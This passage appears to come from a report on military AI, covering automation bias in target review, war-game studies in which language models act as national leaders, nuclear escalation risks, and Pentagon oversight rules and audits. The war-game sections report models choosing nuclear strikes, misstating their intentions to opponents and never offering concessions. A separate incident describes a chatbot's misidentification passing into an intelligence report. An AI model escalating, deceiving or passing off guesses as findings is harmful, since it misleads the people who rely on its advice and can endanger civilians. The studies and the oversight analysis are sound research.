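A reviewer with 14 minutes could compare an old satellite image with a new one, while a reviewer with 36 seconds could probably confirm only that the picture shows a building. These times leave no room for meals, handovers or a phone call to another office, and keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes 30 people in eight-hour shifts.

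An Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But in any headquarters where the number of proposals grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have less time for each proposal.

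Now suppose that 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong and review catches half of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 50 of those pass. More generally,

wrong targets approved = proposals × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If they reject a tenth of the 900 correct ones, they approve 810 correct targets and 50 wrong ones, so 5.8 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. The review has nearly halved the error rate, but few people would call the result safe.

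Better software would help even if it made reviewers less careful. If only 2 per cent of 1,000 proposals were wrong and reviewers caught just a tenth of those, 18 wrong targets would pass instead of 50. Almost all of the improvement would come from the software, and an official would be mistaken to credit the human check.

### Asking for support instead of testing a suspicion

A reviewer can also go wrong by asking the software a bad question. Andrew Moore, who became Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023, described this danger in an interview published on US election night in November 2026. The only available account comes from the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked news agency openly hostile to the US military, so it may have sharpened his wording. In his example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have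 a military connection. He asks the AI for evidence that he is right, and within seconds it returns some 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be the wrong target.

This can happen even if the software invents nothing, because it returns only what the user requested. Many of the items may also come from one source. A single phone that was near the house for a month could produce thousands of location records that together amount to one clue.

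Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why the pile of evidence may be almost worthless:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the house is a target ÷ chance of the finding if it isn't)

Suppose that one in 100 suspicious-looking houses is a target. A search for supporting evidence returns thousands of items for 95 per cent of targets, but also for 80 per cent of ordinary houses, because most streets have a pickup and plenty of phones. Finding thousands of items therefore raises the probability that a house is a target only from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Suppose instead that a separate sensor detects something it would find at 60 per cent of targets but only 0.5 per cent of ordinary houses. That finding alone raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 55 per cent, which still leaves about a 45 per cent chance that the house is ordinary.

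Moore supports military use of AI. Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* reports that he had founded a start-up, Lovelace AI, and had told Congress that the Pentagon lacked urgency in adopting the technology. When he took the CENTCOM job, he told Fox News that the military wanted AI to inform decisions and people to make them. The Young Journalists Club reports that by 2026 he still argued for that division, but wanted users to be able to trace the chain of evidence and consult independent sources before deciding. He also said that the time AI saves should go into human judgment.

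The software in Moore's example follows its instructions, but in the spring of 2026 a chatbot made an error that spread far before anyone caught it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China*, The Moderate Voice's commentary on that story, an analyst had used the chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo. He then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report.

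Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence and found the error. This account rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, human review worked, as Cooper's side could fairly point out, but only at the last moment, after several people had presumably read the report and passed it on. The standard format probably made the mistake harder to notice because it made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding.

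### Which remedies have worked in experiments

In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, volunteers monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, but they were just as likely as the others to miss a problem when the aid gave no warning. The cadets' results fit the first finding, but the West Point test couldn't measure the second kind of error. In targeting, such training might help an officer reject a wrong label but do little to help him notice a school that isn't in the database.

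Displaying the software's uncertainty has also helped in some settings. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had pilots deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only how reliable their decision aid was overall, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled the aircraft less often and was more willing to reverse a decision that wasn't working. But such a display shows only the uncertainty that the software measures. A program might be justifiably 99 per cent confident that a picture shows a particular building, but the database entry that calls it a barracks could be ten years out of date.

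Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that written explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs push users to question the output and verify it independently.

Skitka's experiment also tested adding a second reviewer, a remedy many armies would naturally turn to. Two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. In theory, if two reviewers each independently catch half the errors, 25 of the 100 wrong proposals pass instead of 50. With a fixed staff, each reviewer has half as much time per proposal, but the pair still does better than one person who catches half, as long as each catches at least 30 per cent. These figures assume that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both look at the same label and the same old photograph,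 they will tend to miss the same errors, and each may relax because the other is checking.

The Minab strike seems to have had this weakness. Former military officials told Semafor that reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. But if their information was outdated and they didn't compare new satellite pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer who started from a new image, without seeing the database entry, would have been a much better safeguard than another person approving the same file.

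Interfaces can also make people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Officers working to a commander's deadline may dislike them even more and press for their removal.

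Such designs also need time, which reviewers have less of in a fast campaign. A compulsory 30-second wait would take up little of a 14-minute review but most of a 36-second one. A commander who wants careful review therefore has to limit the number of proposals or hire more reviewers.

### When the machine's advice helps

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI advice did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to produce gains when people were better than the AI at the task and losses when the AI was better, apparently because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

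This gives some support for removing the human from a narrow task with a known answer, such as recognising a type of launcher, once targeting software outperforms analysts at it. The support is weak for an entire strike decision, because judgements about whether civilian deaths would be excessive can't be scored against a known answer. Published figures from 2024 also show that analysts were still clearly better than Maven at identifying objects, which is the situation where combining the two should help most.

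Doctors working with software can find more cancers with less reading, as a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women showed. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists read the higher-risk images twice and most of the others once, instead of reading everything twice. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The software improved the results partly by showing the radiologists where to focus.

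An army could copy that arrangement by automatically checking targets for outdated intelligence, as some targeting experts want, and sending any doubtful target for a longer review. Semafor reports that computer vision can already compare satellite images for changes, but normally only after a person notices something odd and requests the comparison. If the comparison ran on every target, it could point out changes that no one had noticed.

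False alarms are easier to discover in cancer screening than in targeting, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious mark was cancer. Doctors can then learn from these errors, and the hospital can count them. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never learn of the mistake.

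## War games and simulations of speed and escalation

An error that a rushed reviewer misses may destroy one house, but when two armed forces with fast automated systems face each other, the same kind of error could start an exchange of attacks that neither government ordered. Nobody has publicly documented such an exchange, so the evidence comes mostly from war games, in which people or programs act out an invented crisis under fixed rules.

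### How a small incident could grow

Suppose two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats and aircraft. One side's drone mistakes a fishing boat's radar for a weapon's radar and jams it. The jamming also blinds a nearby enemy drone, whose software treats this as an attack and fires. The first side's software registers a lost drone and fires at the boat that controlled the shooter. Both systems have followed their instructions. The commanders are still trying to find out how the exchange began, and their governments may not yet know about it. By the time the leaders confer, each must explain a real loss to enemy fire, which makes restraint harder.

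A deliberate probe could have the same result. A state might send a drone across a boundary just to test the other side's reaction, and the other side might fire a missile before anyone can explain. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars" and the related worry that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

The argument depends on how large each reply is compared with the attack it answers. If that ratio is k, then

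size of the nth reply = size of the first incident × kⁿ

If leaders need ten minutes to confer, people who reply every five minutes will reply twice in that time, while machines that reply every 30 seconds will reply 20 times.

| | Each reply 20% smaller (k = 0.8) | Each reply 20% larger (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 replies | 0.64 times the first incident | 1.4 times |
| After 20 replies | 0.01 times | 38 times |

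Speed alone doesn't cause escalation. If each reply tends to be smaller than the last, fast machines end the incident sooner, but if replies tend to grow, the machines turn it into a battle while leaders are still meeting. The people who write the rules for automated weapons can limit the size of their own side's replies, but not the enemy's.

### The stock-market comparison

Writers on military AI often compare the risk of rapid escalation to the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators found that an investment company's program had begun selling $4.1 billion in futures contracts without regard to price. Fast trading programs then bought and resold the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but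 added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Chicago exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned.

The 2010 flash crash shows that programs can do great damage together even when each works as its owner intended. But the exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, low prices attracted buyers who stopped the fall, and regulators and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a clash between two navies, no one has the power to halt both sides, the sinking of a ship can't be undone, and damage to a ship is more likely to bring reinforcements than to stop the fighting.

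In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading firms let their programs buy and sell all day without human approval for each trade. Navies let few weapons operate this way, and most of those are defensive. Ships and missiles also take minutes or hours to arrive. An exchange at software speed is most plausible in cyberspace, in jamming, or between drones already within range of each other.

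### A game with automated forces

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested the argument with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and they raised or lowered the systems' autonomy to show resolve. In the game, the systems' speed did lead to unintended escalation.

These two findings are connected because a threat is more credible if the side making it can't easily back out, and a weapon on automatic is hard to call back. A player who used the automatic setting to deter the enemy therefore also gave up some of the ability to stop. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain may recognise that an enemy ship has turned away to avoid a fight, but software written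 to track threats may record only a change of course.

RAND called the work exploratory, and its findings come from one war game. The game shows that the mechanism can occur among people who are trying to manage a crisis, but not how often it would.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers later replaced the human players with language models, which made it easy to repeat a game many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model run all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They told the model that its actions would have real consequences. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination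 ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in 0.2 per cent of its actions, which averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation because the eight nations took so many actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once gave as its reason for nuclear action, "We have it! Let's use it." It chose nuclear action about 7 per cent of the time, or roughly 20 times per simulation.

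The study's overall escalation score is less informative than these counts because it can rank a model that took no violent action above one that used nuclear weapons. A nuclear action added 60 points, a violent non-nuclear action 28, and a non-violent escalation, such as a cyberattack, 12. In the same neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violent actions, while Llama-2 averaged 4.4 although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and the score adds up the points for all of them.

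All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues presented them as a proof of concept and acknowledged that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

### The same crisis for experts and models

To judge whether a model is unusually aggressive, researchers need to know what people would do. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The experts worked in 48 teams and chose among 21 actions over two moves. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, 80 times for each version of the instructions.

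GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon select targets.

The fictional president gave three priorities, in order: protect American service members, protect the carrier group and avoid escalation. Surprisingly, when the researchers included these priorities in the instructions, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often and GPT-4 became less inclined to hold fire. The models may have given most weight to the first two priorities, but the experiment doesn't establish why their behavior changed.

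Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, by contrast, made no significant difference. Planners who ask a model to play a cautious Chinese admiral and then a reckless one could therefore get much the same answer twice and wrongly conclude that the admiral's character doesn't matter. The simulated team members also hardly disagreed in their discussions, which removes one of the main reasons for having a team.

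### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

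In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use. That figure covers every option above the threshold, including two that are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat but no nuclear weapons had been used, so the rate of actual nuclear use is probably a little lower but still very high.

Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game accidentally escalated the lesser nuclear options it had picked. Payne had built in a 5 to 15 per cent chance that any nuclear-level action would go one to three steps further than the model intended, without the opponent knowing it was a mistake. At 10 per cent, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. The frequency of accidents in these games therefore reflects Payne's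 assumption, and nobody knows the real figure.

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. If real governments behaved like that, the replies in the strait would rarely become less severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne's rules help explain this. The side that acted more aggressively in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground automatically. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win.

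The instructions mattered too. All three cases of all-out war came from two scenarios with especially alarming briefings. One briefing told each side that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that attacks after reading this may be following its briefing rather than showing a general tendency to choose nuclear war.

But neither the rules nor the briefings made escalation inevitable. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The same model was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but its typical peak with a deadline was close to a final warning before an attack on cities. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline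 from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, got a different result when they let AI players set their own aims. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear strikes occurred only in the third version, in which Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms.

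League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the menu from Payne's design, so they can't tell which change mattered. They contrast their explanation with one by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. A few hundred runs of one model, with the goal and the menu each included or removed independently, could help to decide between the two explanations. More runs of the same design would not help, because any bias in the design would remain.

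| Simulation | Who decided | Runs | Choices | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated forces, 2020 | People with autonomous systems | One game | Included how much autonomy to allow | Not the subject |
| Eight nations, 2024 | Five language models | 150 | 27 actions | None by two models, 0.1 to 0.2% of actions by two, about 7% by one |
| Taiwan Strait, 2024 | 48 expert teams and three models | 80 per model and set of instructions | 21 actions | Not the subject |
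| Nuclear crisis, 2026 | Three newer models | 21 | 30 options | Up to 95% of games |
| Border dispute, 2026 | AI players | A few per version | Free choice | Strikes only when one side had a set goal |

The results in the last column vary too widely to give a single "escalation rate" for language models. The percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of actions and another a share of games. The most consistent finding is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the version, the goal and the wording.

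### What a model's advice could change

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, and Payne writes that no one proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. A real leader would hear from ministers, generals and allies, could telephone the enemy, and would have to live with the consequences. The simulations therefore cannot show how likely a war is.

The simulations are more relevant to advice. The Pentagon is bringing language models onto its classified networks, and a 2018 RAND paper pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. If a model drafts four options for a president and all four are military, it has narrowed his choice before he starts reading. Automation bias could make his staff less likely to add a non-military option.

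Payne's deadline games suggest that a staff officer who tells the model a response is due by dawn may get more aggressive options than a colleague who asks the same question without a time limit. Neither would know that the wording made the difference. They could check in a few minutes by asking both ways and comparing the answers. They could also ask explicitly for concessions, since the models in Payne's games never chose any on their own.

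### Nuclear risk without control of a launch

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, and only one involves giving software authority over launches or target lists. They knew of no state that had done this, and found few that seemed interested. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system of the late Cold War. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected an attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, though it still included a few human operators.

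Shorter decision times are another danger, and fear of AI alone may cause them. A government that believes its rival can plan and strike within minutes may feel it has to act just as fast, even if the rival's software doesn't work. AI can also cause trouble in systems around the nuclear forces, such as the power grid, intelligence databases, or the vehicles that move warheads.

False information is a third route to escalation. Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer flashed the word "launch" at Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it (World Economic Forum, 2018). Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because the computer showed only a handful of missiles and a real American attack would probably have involved hundreds. Satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Better software might avoid that mistake, but its developers have no recordings of a real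 nuclear attack to train it on. A third party could also use AI to fake evidence of an attack to draw two nuclear powers into a war.

AI-assisted hacking could be dangerous even when the hacker is not targeting nuclear weapons. Some communications networks carry both conventional and nuclear orders. If a state breaks into one to disrupt an enemy's air force, the enemy may think it is losing control of its nuclear missiles and is about to face a first strike.

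The last of the six is the threat to hidden forces. Nuclear powers keep submarines at sea so that they can still retaliate after any first strike. AI could help an attacker find them, through the sort of sonar software that China's armed forces have asked companies to build or through cheap underwater drones. But the attacker would need to find every submarine at once. If a country has four at sea and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 66 per cent, leaving a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives with dozens of warheads.

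Few leaders would attack on those odds. But the owner of the submarines can't be sure how good the enemy's sensors are, and so might disperse weapons or prepare to launch sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on these retaliatory forces. It also predicts that automation bias will decline as people gain experience with AI, though nobody can gain much experience of nuclear crises.

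### Whether better information could buy time

Defenders of AI in warning systems reply that it could give leaders more time. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that staff need eight minutes to detect and assess the attack, five to reach the president, and seven to pass on an order and launch before the missiles arrive. The president would have ten minutes to decide. If software cut detection and assessment to three minutes, he would have 15.

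This is a better argument than the similar one for targeting software, because the time saved can't be used to strike more targets. The president has one decision to make, and the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so the president keeps the extra five minutes unless officials shorten the procedure. Software that checks satellite data against radar could also help reject a false alarm like Petrov's.

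The extra decision time disappears if the missile is launched from nearby. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, and the steps other than the decision would take 15 even with the faster software. A government that relies on launching before impact would then have no time to decide, while one that trusts its own submarines to survive can wait for the explosion or for proof that there won't be one. Protecting those submarines does more to give leaders time to decide than any improvement in software could.

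### The US–Chinese statement

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not previously joined the United States in such a statement. The affirmation was therefore a real diplomatic step, even though neither country was known to be planning to give up human control.

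The statement is short and cannot be verified, since neither side will let the other inspect its command software. It also covers only the decision itself. A president who orders a launch because a program misread a satellite image would still be in control in the sense the two leaders affirmed. Of the dangers that Maas and colleagues describe, the statement addresses only automated launch, which was already the least likely in the near term. It does not cover warning, advice, hacking or the tracking of submarines.

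Biden left office two months later. There is no well-documented joint reaffirmation of the statement since then, nor a matching promise from Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

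## Audits, laws and treaty talks on oversight

The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government writes its own rules for other military AI, including drones that search trench lines and target lists in Maven. The United States publishes more of its rules than China or Russia, and its auditors report on whether officials follow them, so most of what outsiders know about oversight concerns American forces.

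### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does.

| Category | Who picks the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator picks a target or a specific group of targets | A drone that follows the truck its pilot marked | Not required |
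| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | A Phalanx in automatic mode | Not required for defending crewed ships and bases against incoming weapons |
| Autonomous | The weapon, with no need for an operator to step in | A Harpy searching for radars | Required |

Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before engineers formally develop it and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

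The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't ban weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The human judgment may come long before the attack, when someone decides where and how to use the weapon. A commander who confirmed that civilians had left a wood, then sent drones to find and attack targets there for an hour, might meet the standard even though nobody saw the targets.

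Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. This is reasonable because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would make a ship's gun unusable. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that an official broke the rule.

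The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also loose. It lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 km/h, each tank could be up to 10 km away, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres, and the tanks they find might not belong to the original group. The directive doesn't settle whether the operator's choice still covers those tanks. If it does, a weapon that searches such a large area on its own could avoid senior review.

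A weapon's category can also depend on its settings. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same drones could become autonomous weapons if a commander removed that step.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, or by about September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Just Security called for the new text to define how tightly an operator must limit a target group, and to cover AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions.

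### Why the directive misses targeting software

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, and the Pentagon doesn't consider Maven one. At Minab, Maven recommended the school from an old database entry, a person approved the strike, and crews launched Tomahawks at the target they had been given. None of these steps would have required a senior review, because no weapon selected a target. The directive also excludes cyber tools, so it would not cover the self-spreading agents that Dubber and Lazar fear.

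Bondar and Mande's proposal to count some command software as a weapon would narrow this gap. It would cover software that picks targets and directs drones to them, but probably not software that only recommends targets to a person, as the American and Israeli systems reportedly do.

Joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack, is the nearest thing to a rulebook for targeting software. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a change usually described as moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It also says that fast wars and enemy AI may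 require completely autonomous systems.

The doctrine's chapter on the future matters to the people who design software and train staffs, since they prepare for the war that doctrine describes, but it doesn't authorise anyone to remove a reviewer today. The document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

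A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets". That can't be literally true if "AI" includes the Phalanx, which can select and fire on targets by itself in automatic mode, so the official presumably meant newer systems.

A 2024 White House memorandum went further than the directive by setting safeguards, such as testing, for AI across national security work. But agencies could waive a safeguard that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", according to the Brennan Center. Officials could apply that description to almost any delay in wartime.

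Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and must report to them periodically until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress also declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. The clause has the same limits as the Lima statement. Neither the reporting duties nor the nuclear clause sets a minimum check for targets that software proposes.

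In a letter of 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had put rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. The Brennan Center argues that Congress should require tests of risky systems both before and during their use, and make the Pentagon disclose known failures. Disclosure would cost less than testing, and it would give outsiders an official account of how often the software is wrong, which they have lacked for every system since the Patriot inquiries.

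### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office published its audit of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme in October 2026, after two years of work. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. They compared the answers with six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and continuous monitoring, which the deputy defence secretary set out in a 2021 memo.

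The tenets are not binding on officials. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction", but that the people building AI tools understood it to be important.

Four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that these four said none of the requirements matched. Requirements define what a supplier must deliver. If an army doesn't require target-recognition software to log every label that an analyst rejects, the supplier has no duty to build the log, and nobody can later count the rejected labels.

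Seven of the ten officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and the other three didn't know. A program can become less accurate without any change to its code. For example, software that learned to recognise frigates from photographs may start to miss them when the enemy repaints the ships or covers their radar masts. Unless someone keeps checking its answers, the crews who rely on it may be slow to find out.

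How serious these answers are depends on which projects they describe, and KJZZ and EconoTimes don't name them. The ten projects range from a search tool for satellite images that is already in use to drone-detecting sensors for a vehicle the Army hasn't finished. Not knowing who monitors a tool that analysts already rely on would be much worse than not knowing who will monitor the sensors, which is understandable at this stage. Czyz noted that some projects were in their early stages.

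The more reassuring answers deserve some caution because officials were describing their own work to auditors. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities, but a board can exist on paper without ever having delayed or rejected a system. The admissions are more credible because the officials had nothing to gain from them.

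GAO cautioned that its sample can't represent the whole department, so the audit shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are. Even if auditors had drawn the ten projects at random from the 378 on the Pentagon's list, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 45 to 280 projects.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes. It came before Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy, so it can't show how that strategy affected oversight. For almost all of the survey period, the main body for coordinating Responsible AI wasn't meeting.

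### A council without meetings and an office without staff

That body, the Responsible AI Working Council, is supposed to let the services share solutions. It held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in the chief AI office blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI (programs like chatbots that produce text or images), according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

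The pause made it harder for Air Force officials to obtain other services' methods while they were building their own oversight system, and for Joint Staff officials to coordinate tasks from the department's 2022 plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. The council has met again since, but it still had no charter when GAO reported, so no document required further meetings.

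The 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Few people were available to finish them. The Pentagon had authorised ten positions for the Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year, three people could spend about 14 hours on each of the 378 projects annually, and ten could spend about 48. The armed services do most of the work on their own projects, with tools and guidance from the division, but three people can't support many project teams.

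Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. According to GAO, the Pentagon had moved the chief AI office in August 2025, so that it reported to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of the deputy defence secretary. The move may help engineers and overseers work together, but it also means the overseers report to someone whose job is to produce new technology.

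GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, and it didn't answer NPR's question about when it would.

The Pentagon's record on earlier advice gives some reason for doubt. GAO had recommended that the department set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI staffing and responsibilities. Republican congressman Don Bacon had said in May 2025 that the department had enough principles but often lacked clarity about responsibility.

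GAO's recommendations would take little time or money, though Hegseth would probably say his department doesn't need more committees. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable", and he has a point about committees that delay a useful tool and improve nothing. But a charter can be a few pages long, and seven more employees at $200,000 each would cost $1.4 million a year, about 0.01% of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026.

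### Fewer testers and fewer people to prevent civilian harm

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also oversees realistic tests of weapons before troops depend on them. Its director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary and doesn't work for the programmes being tested. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, saying much of its work was redundant.

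Halving the number of overseers does not necessarily halve the number of tests, because the services carry out most tests themselves. But a service that has spent years on a drone wants it to pass, and the remaining overseers can examine fewer test plans just as machine learning makes more testing necessary.

Statistics show how much more. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that

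error rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times. To meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models, they would have to run 100 trials a day for this one kind of error. Computers can run trials on stored pictures much faster, but flights over real terrain, with camouflage and bad weather, take people and time.

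The cuts to civilian protection went deeper, removing about 90 per cent of the staff. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon "shuttered most of its civilian protection efforts". Congress wrote one of the affected institutions, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in 2022, so the Pentagon can shrink it but can't lawfully abolish it unless Congress changes the law.

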